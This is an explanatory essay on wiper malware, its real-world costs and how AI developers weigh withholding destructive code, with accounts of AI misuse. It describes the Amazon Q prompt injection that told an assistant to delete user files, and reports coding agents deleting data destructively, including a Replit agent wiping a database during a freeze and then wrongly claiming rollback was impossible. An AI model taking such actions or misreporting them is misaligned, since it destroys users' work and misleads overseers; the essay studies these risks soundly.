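# Requests for Destructive or Wiper Code from Chat Models: The Danger and How Developers Decide What to Withhold

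## What destructive code is and what it is not

People sometimes ask chat models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, to write software that deliberately destroys data or leaves computers unusable. Software also deletes data for ordinary reasons, and most requests that involve deletion are innocent. The companies that develop these models therefore have to distinguish destructive code from code that deletes data routinely. Security specialists were drawing the necessary distinctions well before chat models existed.

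*Handling Destructive Malware*, guidance from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, defines destructive malware as malicious code designed to destroy data. More fully, destructive code is software that someone writes to destroy data or make machines unusable without their owner's consent. Software that does this by accident has a bug, and software that does it with the owner's agreement is a maintenance tool. A program written to destroy a company's records is still destructive code if it crashes halfway, because the definition depends on the effect its author intended.

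The best-known type of destructive code is the wiper, malicious software whose main purpose is to destroy data beyond recovery. The Aerospace Corporation, a US research organisation that catalogues attacks on spacecraft, defines wipers by their objective, which is irreversible loss rather than concealment or profit. This is the right way to define them because results vary. CSA's *A Closer Look At Wiper Malware* (2022), a bulletin from Singapore's national cybersecurity agency, notes that some wiper attacks cripple a computer but leave file contents that a specialist may still be able to recover. The words "main purpose" also keep the definition narrow. The same bulletin describes a toolkit for attacking industrial equipment, which researchers discovered in 2022 before anyone had used it to cause damage. The toolkit counts as destructive code because it could permanently disable devices,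 but "wiper" would be a poor name for it because it could also lock operators out of them or give an intruder a foothold in the rest of the network.

### Ransomware, spyware and ordinary erasure

Ransomware is malicious software that locks data and demands payment for its return. A victim may not be able to tell it from a wiper at first, because the files won't open in either case. A ransomware gang can unlock the data and has a financial reason to, since victims stop paying a gang that never gives anything back. A wiper destroys data, so the attacker usually has no recovery to sell. CSA reports that experts think attackers mostly use wipers to cover their tracks after stealing information, or simply to disrupt.

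Some wipers are disguised as ransomware. NotPetya, which spread around the world in 2017, displayed a ransom demand but had no way to restore the data, so victims who paid got nothing. Its purpose and effect made it a wiper. The same test applies to requests to a chat model. Someone who asks for "ransomware" with no way to restore the files is asking for a wiper. Faulty ransomware that fails to unlock files after payment leaves the victim in about the same position as a wiper would, but it is still ransomware because its purpose was to extort money.

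Spyware is easier to distinguish from destructive code because it collects information in secret. It needs the machine to keep working and the owner to notice nothing, whereas a wiper's damage reveals its presence. An intruder may well use both, stealing information first and then wiping the machine to hide the theft.

Legitimate erasure software is hard to distinguish from a wiper. A hospital scrapping an old server wants the patient records on it to be unrecoverable, and people selling used laptops want the same for their own files. Vendors openly sell disk-erasure tools for this purpose, and customers prefer the thorough ones. These tools have the same effect on a disk as a wiper, and the only difference is that the owner has consented.

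### The same deletion, with and without permission

The same program can be used for maintenance or sabotage. Suppose a company tells a technician to wipe fifty retired computers, and the technician does it with a small program. If the company then fires the technician, who comes back that evening and runs the same program on fifty computers still in use, that is sabotage.

The example also shows that access does not imply consent. A working password lets someone give a machine instructions whether or not its owner has agreed to them. According to CSA, public reports on the 2012 wiper attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco suggest that an insider with privileged access released the software. Authorisation is the owner's permission for particular acts on a system, so permission to maintain a database does not extend to emptying it.

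A tool or piece of knowledge is dual use when it can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. OpenAI applied this idea to its own products in the system card for GPT-5.2-Codex, a programming model. A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. According to the card, defenders need much of what attackers use so that they can test repairs, respond to break-ins and train staff, but the same code can be used in large-scale disruptive attacks.

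A chat model has little basis for telling whether a request for code that permanently deletes data is legitimate, because it has only the conversation to go on. It generally cannot verify who owns the machine, and anyone can falsely claim to own it. A few requests make a harmful purpose clear, such as a request to destroy a former employer's records. Many do not, and a developer who blocked every request that mentioned permanent deletion would refuse legitimate users such as hospitals as well as saboteurs.

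### When a model writes destructive code on request

News stories about AI and lost data tend to confuse three different things. A person may ask a model to write destructive code. A person may tell a coding agent, a model that can also run commands and change files, to destroy something. Or a coding agent may delete data by mistake while doing a legitimate task.

When a model only writes destructive code, the code does nothing until a person uses it. This delay offers limited protection, because the person can copy or alter the code and use it against others months later, and the developer can't take it back. The developer can reliably intervene only before or during the model's answer.

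Developers have several tools for handling such requests. A usage policy sets out what people may use a developer's models for. A refusal is when a model declines all or part of a request. A classifier is a separate automated system that sorts requests or answers into categories, here to decide which ones to block or send for review. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company runs such classifiers in addition to the model's own training, and some can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still producing it.

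### When someone tells a coding agent to destroy data

A coding agent can carry out a deletion itself, as well as write the code for it. This is usually harmless, since programmers often ask agents to remove their own old files. Deletion becomes dangerous when the instruction comes from someone with no right to give it, who may not be the user. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants text in material that an agent will read, hoping the agent will treat it as an instruction. In its system card for GPT-5-Codex, an earlier programming model, OpenAI named the loss of every file on a computer or in a database as one possible result.

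Something close to that nearly happened in July 2025, when an outsider got hostile text into the public code of Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant that can be added to the popular code editor Visual Studio Code. *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (SC Media, 2025) reports that a person who took responsibility said they had submitted the first change on 13 July, and that the official release of 17 July contained the planted text. The text instructed the assistant to delete the user's local files and the resources the user kept in Amazon's cloud. *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (AWSInsider, 2025) recounts that the text presented this deletion as "cleaning". An attacker who knows that agents do routine maintenance would be expected to describe sabotage in those terms.

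No customer lost anything. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), a bulletin from Amazon's cloud division, confirms that the malicious code went out to users in version 1.84.0 but could not run because of a syntax error. Amazon withdrew that version and issued a clean one. Press reports often cite more than 964,000 installations, but that figure counts every installation since the extension's launch, so fewer people must have received the bad version. Because the code never ran, the case doesn't show whether the assistant would have followed the instructions.

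In later tests for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the security company Gray Swan tried 1,810 selected prompt injections, or planted instructions, on OpenAI's models acting as agents. The attacks' goals included data destruction, theft and unauthorised payments. Given fifteen attempts per scenario, they succeeded an estimated 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of July 2026, and 8.5% against its successor, GPT-6 Astra. The published figures do not separate destruction from the other goals. They also assume a determined attacker with prepared material, so they are a poor guide to what an ordinary user is likely to meet. Even so, an 8.5% success rate matters when an attack could erase someone's entire disk.

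### When a coding agent deletes data by mistake

In the same month as the Amazon affair, a coding agent from the company Replit destroyed a live database with no attacker involved. Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was trying out the agent and documenting the experiment on social media. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent wiped records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze", when nobody was supposed to change the working system. The agent then told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back to its earlier state. This was wrong, and Lemkin recovered the data himself.

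The agent's apology, in which it wrote that it had panicked, deserves little weight, though much of the coverage dwelt on it. A model asked to explain itself produces a plausible explanation, and this one had just been wrong about the rollback, which could be checked. The response from Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, is more informative. He announced an automatic separation between development databases and the ones customers depend on, better rollback, and a mode that lets the agent plan but not act. These changes are unrelated to refusing harmful requests, and Lemkin had made none. A model with flawless judgement about wipers could still have deleted his database.

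OpenAI treats accidental data loss as a separate problem and trains its models specifically to avoid it. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) points out that simple instructions to clean up a folder or reset a piece of work can conceal operations that permanently lose data. OpenAI had also noticed that its coding models were more likely to attempt something destructive when they came across changes the user had made while the agent was working. An agent that finds unfamiliar edits in its way may undo them, erasing the user's work.

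OpenAI addressed this problem during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. A second model simulated a user and kept making edits that clashed with the agent's own, and the agent received a reward if it finished without reverting them. OpenAI also added standing instructions to one version of the product so that the agent would tell the user about a conflict before continuing. By default, Codex agents also work inside a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits the damage from attacks or mistakes by restricting file changes to the current project.

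OpenAI tests agents by giving them a demanding task and placing a user's changes and data where the agent might overwrite them. For leaving the user's work alone, OpenAI reported scores of 0.88 for GPT-5.5, 0.83 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.73 for Luna, the smallest GPT-5.6 model. When the agent also had to complete the task correctly, GPT-5.5 and Sol both scored 0.44. The tasks are deliberately awkward, so the scores don't measure how often accidents happen in everyday use, but they suggest that accidents remain a substantial risk.

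GPT-5.6 accidentally deleted some users' files within a week of its release in July 2026. Willison (2026), a software developer and popular blogger, quoted OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on "a handful of reports" of unexpected deletions, most commonly when users had given the agent full access and turned off the sandbox. Sottiaux called the deletions an "honest mistake". The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* adds that OpenAI considered them extremely rare, accepted that they should not happen even in the unprotected mode, and promised extra safeguards.

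Newer models do better in tests. In simulated office work with ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files, OpenAI recorded destructive actions in 2.9% of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.0% for GPT-6 Astra. When the models could read a policy telling them when to stop and ask the user, as they normally can, the rate was 0.0% for all of them. This suggests that much of the problem is agents not knowing when to ask. OpenAI warns that a lack of observed failures in its tests does not establish reliability elsewhere. The problem is also not limited to OpenAI. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in late September 2026 that an agent running on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

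An AI agent that destroys data has not always made a simple mistake. Anthropic acknowledges in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. The company's analysis of the model's internal workings indicates that it represents those actions as transgressive while carrying them out. This is still very different from a wiper, whose author wants the data gone, because the user wanted some other job done and the agent accepted the loss of data in order to do it.

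## What wiper attacks have cost

Destroying data is arguably a distinct kind of harm, worse than stealing it or holding it to ransom, because the loss may be permanent, the victim cannot buy the data back, and the damage may reach people the attacker never meant to hit. CSA makes a version of each point in its bulletin on wipers. If these points are right, the developer of a chat model has good reason to be stricter about destructive code than about most other malicious software.

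The wiper attacks since 2012 vary in how well they support the argument. One wiper spread around the world and cost billions of dollars. The other well-documented attacks did most of their damage to their intended targets, and the large companies among the victims were operating again within weeks.

### Shamoon at Saudi Aramco

On 15 August 2012, the Shamoon wiper hit Saudi Aramco, Saudi Arabia's state oil company. The company said in a statement published by The Register (2012) that the attack had affected about 30,000 workstations, which it had since cleaned and returned to service. Staff resumed normal business on 25 August, after the Eid holiday. Oil production ran on isolated networks and continued throughout. Silicon UK, a technology news site, reported that the company's databases remained intact.

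On this account, the attack disrupted Aramco for ten days, some of which fell during a holiday. But Aramco had good reason to play down the damage, and outsiders doubted its version. CSA reports that the computers were useless and that Aramco had to replace them. Tofino Security, a company that protects industrial networks, quoted the blogger Constantine von Hoffman, who thought nobody could destroy 30,000 workstations "without causing a vast amount of damage". On 29 August the attackers posted Aramco usernames and passwords online. According to CCDCOE's *Shamoon (2012)*, an entry in a legal reference work from a NATO-accredited research centre, this proved that they still had access to the network. Aramco's statement gave no cost. But even von Hoffman had spoken to nobody who thought the attack had interrupted the flow of oil.

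Responsibility for the attack is also unsettled. A group calling itself the Cutting Sword of Justice claimed it, while US intelligence officials blamed Iran but, CCDCOE notes, offered no specific evidence. According to Al Defaiya's *Cyber Attack Damaged 30,000 Saudi Aramco Computers* (2012), the Saudi Interior Ministry told reporters that an organised group had attacked from outside the kingdom and that no Aramco employees or contractors took part. The ministry's account contradicts public reports, cited by CSA, that an insider was involved.

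### NotPetya

NotPetya, a wiper disguised as ransomware, struck on 27 June 2017. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cites the security company ESET's estimate that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine. The damage elsewhere made NotPetya the standard example of a wiper that spread out of control. The Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, recorded in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023) that it reached at least 64 countries. At the drug company Merck, it infected about 10,000 machines within ninety seconds and eventually more than 40,000.

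Maersk, the Danish shipping company, had to rebuild its computer systems almost from scratch. According to the trade publication Supply Chain Dive, Maersk's chairman said the company reinstalled 45,000 PCs and more than 4,000 servers in ten days, a job that would normally take at least six months. Its volume of business fell by 20% during that time. In Maersk's *Annual Magazine 2017/18* (2018), the chief executive said the attack had reduced profit by $250–300 million. The company's underlying profit for 2017 was $356 million.

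The attack also reached hospitals. *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2020) describes its effects on Heritage Valley, a Pennsylvania health system with two hospitals and dozens of smaller sites. Staff could not access patient histories or laboratory records. They lost the computer systems for surgery, cardiology and radiology for about a week, and administrative systems for almost a month. The department called this a threat to public health and safety, though the New Jersey court noted no evidence that NotPetya had injured or killed anyone.

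NotPetya is the clearest evidence that wiper victims can't recover by paying. The court recorded that victims paid thousands of dollars within hours, and they got nothing in return. Compensation for the attack was slow. SecurityWeek's *Court Rules in Favor of Merck in $1.4 Billion Insurance Claim* reports that Merck claimed $1.4 billion from its property insurers. Most of them refused, citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action". Several had settled by the time the appeal court ruled for Merck in May 2023, nearly six years after the attack, but $699 million of cover was still in dispute.

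The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military for NotPetya in February 2018. In October 2020 a US grand jury indicted six officers of Russian military intelligence, the GRU, accusing several of them of developing parts of the malware. These are accusations, and the trial court in the Merck case ruled without having to decide who was responsible. If the governments are right, the attack spread further than the Russian military intended, because the court's list of victims includes Rosneft, Russia's largest oil producer, and the Russian steel company Evraz.

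### Where the ten billion dollars comes from

Sources usually put the damage from NotPetya at $10 billion. CSA and others attribute this estimate to the White House, but the White House statement of February 2018 refers only to "billions of dollars in damage".

Johansmeyer (2026), in *Rewriting History*, collected public estimates of the losses from 24 large cyber events since 1998. For NotPetya, he chose $10 billion because he considered the source of that estimate, the US government, the most credible available. However, he cites a 2018 *Wired* article for the number and does not explain how officials arrived at it. He says it became the standard figure partly because popular media used it.

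The other estimates are not much better. One of the five in Johansmeyer's data, $8 billion, comes from his own off-the-cuff remark at an insurance workshop. Two more, $3 billion and $57 billion, are the ends of a range in *Systemic Cyber Risk and Aggregate Impacts* (Welburn and Strong, 2021), a study by the research organisation RAND of how losses spread between businesses that depend on each other. Johansmeyer discards both as outliers, objecting to the fluid method and the wide range. That seems too quick, since a wide range may be justified when most victims have not published their losses. The estimates he keeps agree closely, but he warns that published figures often repeat one another.

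Documented losses come to much less than $10 billion. Maersk lost up to $300 million. The Department of Justice put the combined losses of Heritage Valley, the FedEx subsidiary TNT Express and an unnamed large US drug manufacturer at nearly $1 billion. Merck's insurance claim alone was larger than that total, so if Merck is the unnamed manufacturer, the two figures must count different things. Even with any overlap counted twice, all these figures add up to less than $3 billion. Other victims, above all in Ukraine, may well account for the rest of the $10 billion, but the evidence supports only "several billion dollars".

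The White House also called NotPetya the most costly cyber-attack in history. On Johansmeyer's list it ranks tenth, at $13 billion in 2025 dollars, far behind the SoBig and MyDoom outbreaks of 2003 and 2004, at about $73 billion each. The ranking is not very reliable, because the older estimates rely heavily on one firm, mi2g, whose critics accused it of spreading fear. Still, the ranking is a reason not to assume that destroying data costs more than other large-scale disruption.

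### The wipers used against Ukraine

A burst of new wipers accompanied Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. *Overview of the 9 Distinct Data Wipers Used in the Ukraine War* (2022), by Recorded Future, a company that tracks cyber threats, covers the weeks before the invasion and roughly the first two months of fighting. CSA, relying on Ukrainian officials, counted at least eight wipers, whose targets included government agencies, banks and utilities.

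Only one of the nine wipers could spread by itself, and its creators had confined it to the victim's own network. They may have done this because NotPetya had also hit Russian victims, though Russia's losses seem to have been bearable. The Irregular Warfare Initiative, a US research group, cites a reported loss to Russia of $1.85 billion, or 0.12% of its economy, from all cyber attacks in 2017. The wipers of 2022 are good evidence that a destructive attack need not spread around the world.

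They are weaker evidence that it will stay where its authors want it. On the day of the invasion, a wiper disabled tens of thousands of modems belonging to customers of the satellite company Viasat. According to CSA, the attack cut internet connections in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and disrupted remote monitoring and control of 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. The wiper did not have to spread from Ukraine to Germany, because customers in both countries relied on the same service. An attacker who targets shared infrastructure can therefore harm outsiders even if the wiper does not spread.

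The total damage is unknown. Public accounts of the campaign mostly give the number of wipers, not the number of ruined computers, and a country at war has little reason to publish its losses or how long it took to recover. Recorded Future described the most recent attempts as unsuccessful and judged the campaign consistent with earlier Russian state operations. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Five Russian GRU Officers and One Civilian Charged* announced charges over pre-invasion attacks on Ukraine.

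Earlier attacks are a more serious precedent for utilities. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that the same GRU unit used two pieces of destructive software in attacks between December 2015 and December 2016, causing blackouts in Ukraine. A power cut can endanger people who own none of the affected data, and a count of erased computers does not include that harm.

### GigaWiper, Stryker and the hospitals

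Microsoft found GigaWiper in October 2025, while intruders were wiping networks it was observing, and described it publicly on 9 July 2026. The malware combines spying with several kinds of destruction, including one that imitates ransomware but leaves no way to recover the files. It is evidence that somebody is still investing in wipers. Poireault (2026), in *New ‘GigaWiper’ Malware Combines Espionage & Destructive Capabilities*, reports that Microsoft shared no information about the victims. He gives no figures for machines lost, cost or recovery time, and does not name a culprit.

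The attack on Stryker, an American maker of medical equipment, is much better documented. It began on 11 March 2026 and, according to the chief executive, wiped 40,000 laptops. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reported that ordering, shipping and manufacturing stopped for weeks and that operations were not restored until the first week of April. Stryker gave no total cost. Its sales grew by 2.6% in the first quarter, compared with between 10% and nearly 12% in every quarter of 2025, and one analyst estimated that they fell about $317 million short of forecasts. The company kept its full-year forecast because executives expected to recover most of the delayed business.

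Stryker said in its *Customer Updates* (2026) that shipping delays from the attack had forced some patients' operations with personalised implants to be rescheduled, although its products remained safe to use. It also said that it had found no malicious activity directed at customers or suppliers. An Iran-linked group called Handala claimed responsibility, but Bloomberg's *Cyberattack Hits Stryker; Pro-Iran Group Claims Credit* (2026) reported on the day of the attack that neither Stryker nor any cybersecurity agency had confirmed an Iranian role.

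The malicious file that Stryker described helped the intruders hide. The company did not say that the file erased anything, although Cybersecurity Dive calls this a wiper attack. The attackers may not have needed a purpose-built wiper, in which case a chat model's refusal to write one would have made no difference.

Other recent attacks on health care do not clearly count as wiper attacks. In November 2026 the University Hospital of Guadeloupe had to postpone surgeries, suspend some cancer treatments and go back to pen and paper. Antoniuk (2026), in *Suspected ransomware attack disrupts cancer treatments, surgeries at Guadeloupe hospital*, reports that France's cybersecurity agency suspected ransomware. The same month, McLaughlin (2026), in *Health intel-sharing group warns industry in wake of cyberattack*, reported attacks on cold storage systems, including one at a French blood bank. Attacks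 on cold storage can do harm without erasing any data. Whether a hospital's files are locked or erased also makes little difference to a patient whose treatment is late. The difference between wipers and ransomware therefore matters less in the first days of an attack than the argument for a distinct harm implies, though it matters more later if the hospital has no other copy of its files.

### Backups and the profit motive

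Victims with backups can recover data that a wiper destroys. In December 2018 a variant of Shamoon hit Saipem, an Italian oil services company whose biggest customer is Saudi Aramco. The Journal of Petroleum Technology reported that it disabled 300 to 400 servers and up to 100 PCs, out of about 4,000 machines. Saipem's head of digital said the company would lose no data because it had backups. CSA recommends keeping backups offline and away from the main site, since a wiper may also destroy any it can reach.

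Wiper attacks can still cause large losses when the victim has backups. Maersk lost hundreds of millions of dollars, and Stryker lost weeks of production. In these victims' own accounts, the lasting damage is mostly lost time and business, with little sign of permanently lost records. But those accounts come from large companies that could afford to rebuild. A small firm or a private person with only one copy of their data may lose it for good, and is unlikely to publish a report about it. The public record therefore probably understates how often destruction is permanent and overstates the typical financial loss.

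Few criminals have a reason to cause that kind of loss, since a ransom depends on the victim's hope of getting the data back. The suspects in the cases above are mostly states or groups with a political cause. The profit motive limits demand for wipers, but it does not deter attackers who have a grudge or are fighting a war.

The argument that wipers cause a distinct harm holds only in a narrower form. Whether a loss is permanent depends largely on the victim's preparation, and paying the attacker is useless even for a victim who can afford to rebuild. Worldwide spread is rare, but NotPetya alone accounts for most of the recorded financial losses in these cases, so a developer who judged destructive code by the typical attack would overlook most of the cost.

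## What a chat model adds for an attacker

Wiper attacks can be very expensive, but a chat model's refusal to write a wiper prevents harm only if the model's help would have made a difference. Refusing only briefly delays a saboteur who could find equivalent code elsewhere in ten minutes, and it prevents no damage if the saboteur was never going to get into the victim's network.

Uplift is how much a model's help adds to what a person could have done without it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on people the company caught abusing its Claude models, defines uplift as the extra harm that AI allows an attacker to cause, and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. An attacker can therefore gain uplift without learning anything new, for example by using a model to write in an afternoon what would otherwise have taken them a month. Nobody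 can rerun an attack without the model to see what would have happened, so most published statements about uplift are informed guesses.

### The argument for withholding destructive code

The argument needs four premises:

1. A chat model can write working destructive code.
2. Some people who want to destroy data do not already have such code.
3. The lack of code is a real obstacle for them, so some would go on to do damage if they had it.
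4. Some of them will not get the code elsewhere after one developer's model refuses.

Refusing could be justified even if it stopped only a few attacks, since NotPetya alone cost several billion dollars. But it can only stop attackers who can get into a network and have no wiper of their own. A military intelligence agency can write its own wipers, while a bored teenager who has none probably has no way into a company's network either.

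### A wiper that AI probably wrote

The best evidence that models can write destructive code comes from Poland. On 29 December 2025, in snow and low temperatures, attackers tried to sabotage more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a heat and power plant that supplies almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, the Polish team that investigated, compares the attacks to arson. MITRE's *LazyWiper* (2026), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack methods and malware, reports that analysts believe a large language model, the type of AI behind chat models, generated the wiper aimed at the manufacturer. The Hacker News (2026) reports only a suspicion that a model helped develop the core wiping function.

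The accounts also differ on the malware. The Hacker News links LazyWiper to the manufacturer and a different wiper to the heat plant, whereas CERT Polska's summary describes the malware at the two sites as identical and does not mention AI. Both could be right if the attackers tried two wipers at the manufacturer. CERT Polska calls the manufacturer's case an attempt and does not say whether the company lost any data.

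A model probably added little to the attack in Poland, though it may have saved the attackers some time. CERT Polska found that their infrastructure overlapped heavily with that of a group known for its interest in the energy sector and its ability to attack industrial equipment. Such a group could presumably have written a wiper itself, and if The Hacker News is right, it already had another one. Neither MITRE nor The Hacker News names the model, so it is unclear whether the developer's safeguards failed or whether there were any.

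LazyWiper is the one good candidate for an AI-written wiper. The AI developers' own threat reports contain nothing comparable. Anthropic's cases from December 2025 to August 2026 include espionage, data theft and extortion, but no wiper. OpenAI's February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), covers scams and covert propaganda, and its June report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), covers only propaganda. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers using AI on an industrial scale, but its main findings do not include an AI-written wiper. SC Media's *Microsoft details GigaWiper destructive backdoor assembled from older tools* (2026) does not mention AI when it explains how that wiper was made.

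There may be other cases that nobody has recognised. The companies publish only selected cases and see mainly what happens on their own services. Investigators who find malware on a victim's machine often have to infer from its style that AI wrote it. Google attributed one attack program to AI partly because it contained tutorial-like explanations and an invented severity score. An attacker who tidied up the code would remove such clues. OpenAI has caught scammers asking its model to remove long dashes from their messages, apparently because people saw them as a sign of AI.

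Models can almost certainly write wipers, whatever the true number of AI-written ones. Check Point Research (2026), part of an Israeli security company, studied a malware framework called VoidLink, which a developer built by directing an AI agent. The agent wrote more than 88,000 lines of working code in under a week, on a project that Check Point estimates would normally have taken three teams 30 weeks. A simple wiper requires far less code than VoidLink.

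### Refused requests, working malware and completed attacks

Figures on AI misuse are easy to misread because they cover very different events. When a model refuses a request, the developer has a record of it and the person can try somewhere else. If it helps, the person may never use the software, or may use it in an attack that fails.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) covers several groups, including Russian-speaking criminals, that sought help with malware. OpenAI reported that its models had consistently refused openly malicious requests. The groups mostly got help with tasks that looked innocent on their own. OpenAI thinks they probably put that help to harmful use elsewhere, but it could not verify what they did outside its service.

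*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses a much larger set of cases, 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for misuse related to hacking. Of these, 560 had used AI to develop malware. The accounts were chosen because Anthropic had enough detail about them, and the count does not show how many of the 560 were used to attack anybody.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. Traditional formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so someone who had built working malware with Claude but had no known victim would score zero for impact and therefore zero overall. The Anthropic score instead adds up the person's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm requested, and the observed or potential impact, so the same person still gets a substantial score. This makes sense for a company that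 wants to catch people before they attack, but it also means that the score does not predict whether an attack will succeed. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. The rise is worrying, but Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain some of it, and it does not mean that the number of victims rose at the same rate.

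Investigators have found AI-written code in real intrusions. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) describes one from 3 June 2026 that the security company Huntress studied. The intruder ran an AI-written script that mapped the victim's network but did not destroy anything. The script's title included the phrases "100% Working" and "FULLY FIXED", which suggests that earlier versions had bugs.

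None of these cases is a confirmed example of AI-written code destroying a victim's data. The attack on the Polish manufacturer comes closest, but its outcome has not been published.

### Malicious software already circulates

One objection to withholding wiper code is that many wipers already exist and attackers can reuse them, so a model that writes another adds little. Microsoft, for example, traced parts of GigaWiper to older malware. OpenAI's findings of October 2025 also support this objection. It found no evidence that its models had given attackers novel offensive capabilities, and it found nothing that the Russian-speaking criminals could not have got from several public sources. In a shorter statement, OpenAI (2025) wrote that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster".

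GigaWiper is a poor example of free circulation, though, because Microsoft's analysis suggests that a single developer was behind the older tools, and reusing one's own code doesn't show what a stranger could obtain. OpenAI's finding is stronger evidence, but it rests on a demanding standard, since code can be unoriginal and still be more than the person asking for it could write. The finding is also more than a year old, and OpenAI has an interest in reporting that its products are safe.

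A month later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) reached the more alarming conclusion that attackers had moved beyond using AI for productivity and were deploying new AI-enabled malware in active operations. *AI-based malware makes attacks stealthier and more adaptive* (Geller, 2025) reported that Google had found at least five such malware families, and that researchers had until then mostly seen hackers use AI to write deceptive messages.

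The two companies were largely looking at different things. OpenAI examined what people had asked its models to do, while Google described malware that uses AI to change its behaviour during an attack. Malware that has to query a company's model while it runs gives the company a chance to interfere, which it doesn't have with a finished wiper that runs without the model. Google later examined a malicious Android program that relied on its Gemini model and disabled the assets associated with the program.

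A better reply to the objection is that new code is harder to recognise. Traditional antivirus software compares files with samples of known malware, so it will probably catch a copy of a famous wiper. According to SC Media, that method was ineffective against the script in the Huntress case because the script was a one-off. Anthropic describes a more systematic case, in which a suspected Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products were detecting its malware and rebuild it until the products no longer detected it. Neither case involved a wiper, but the same problem would arise with one.

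New code does not defeat every defence. At the Polish heat plant, security software blocked the wiper when the attackers tried to run it. Such software can check what a program does as well as what its code looks like, so it can detect a new wiper when it starts destroying data. One-off code therefore helps attackers most against victims who rely on older antivirus products, who probably include many small firms and private individuals.

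A model can also adapt code to a particular victim's systems, which a wiper copied from elsewhere may not suit. Anthropic reports that AI has made it much easier for intruders to understand unfamiliar and obscure computer systems. In the spring of 2026, a politically motivated hacker used Claude against European parties, media organisations and think tanks, building some tools on the spot for the victims' systems. The hacker also tampered with one victim's backups so that restoring them would have brought the infection back. The aim was apparently to keep access, but a saboteur with the same ability could do lasting damage, because victims usually need backups to recover from a wiper. Such tailoring mostly helps attackers who are already inside the network, because they can see what is there.

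### Getting in is often harder than destroying data

A wiper is useless to someone who cannot run it on the victim's machines, and for many attackers getting that far is most of the work. At the Polish heat plant, the intruders infiltrated the network over a long period, stole sensitive information and gained control of privileged accounts before they tried to destroy anything. GigaWiper, too, is used only after an attacker has gained access. Once inside, an intruder may not need malware at all, as the attack on Stryker suggests. TechBriefly (2026) reports that 82% of the intrusions detected by the security company CrowdStrike involved no malware, part of a continuing shift towards stolen credentials. Most intruders want to steal things, so this figure is weaker evidence about saboteurs, but it does show that an attacker can do a lot with a working password.

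Activity on the banned Claude accounts is consistent with this. Only 2.8% of the 13,873 actions that Guru and colleagues recorded belonged to the "impact" stage of an attack, which would include destroying data. The figures don't show whether attackers rarely needed help with destruction, whether they rarely wanted to destroy anything, or whether some gave up asking because Claude refused.

Models now also help attackers break in. The politically motivated hacker Anthropic described acted alone, targeted 42 organisations and got inside at least 14. In another Anthropic case, criminals went from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Guru and colleagues offer some support for this. Across their 832 accounts, technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28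 with the rest of the risk score, so a person's skill was a weak guide to how dangerous their use of AI looked. However, the score rests on Anthropic's own judgements.

AI has let state-backed hackers work faster and on a larger scale. In *How AI is enabling faster, more dangerous cyber warfare*, Sabin (2026) reported in November that a China-linked group had used an AI-powered tool called Artex to target more than 200 organisations in 14 countries in 11 days. Sabin does not say how often the group got in. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers, who tested Artex, found it far faster than a human at probing websites for weaknesses, but said such tools still need a weakness to exploit. Destructive attacks do not depend on AI, and Sabin notes that no clear evidence links it to that month's sabotage of refrigeration systems in Europe.

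This reply supports withholding in general more than it supports withholding wipers. If breaking in is the harder part, a developer prevents more harm by refusing to help with that. Refusing to write destructive code matters most for people who already have access, such as insiders. The fired technician from the earlier example has a working password and a motive, and for a less skilled colleague in the same position, the code might be the only obstacle. But even that colleague may not need a wiper, because an employee with broad access can delete a great deal using the ordinary tools of the job. A purpose-built wiper would destroy data more thoroughly and perhaps on more systems. The code is therefore a real obstacle for a fairly narrow group, though some of them are in a position to do serious damage.

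### Open-weight models

The most serious objection is that a refusal may just send the person to another model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download it and run it on their own hardware. The developer then cannot review requests or ban users, and no separate system checks the answers unless the user installs one. OpenAI concedes much of the point in its cybersecurity plan, where it predicts that AI with advanced hacking abilities will "almost certainly" become available worldwide and describes the current lead as temporary.

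Attackers already move between models. OpenAI found in October 2025 that a group of Chinese-language accounts was using ChatGPT to research what it could automate with DeepSeek, a Chinese company's model. The group that used Artex a year later combined it with DeepSeek and a commercial model. Zohaib Ahmed, who runs a company that sells deepfake detection software, told IT Brew that banned users move from one provider to the next, so restrictions on individual models cannot be enough. He has a commercial interest in that argument, but both cases support it.

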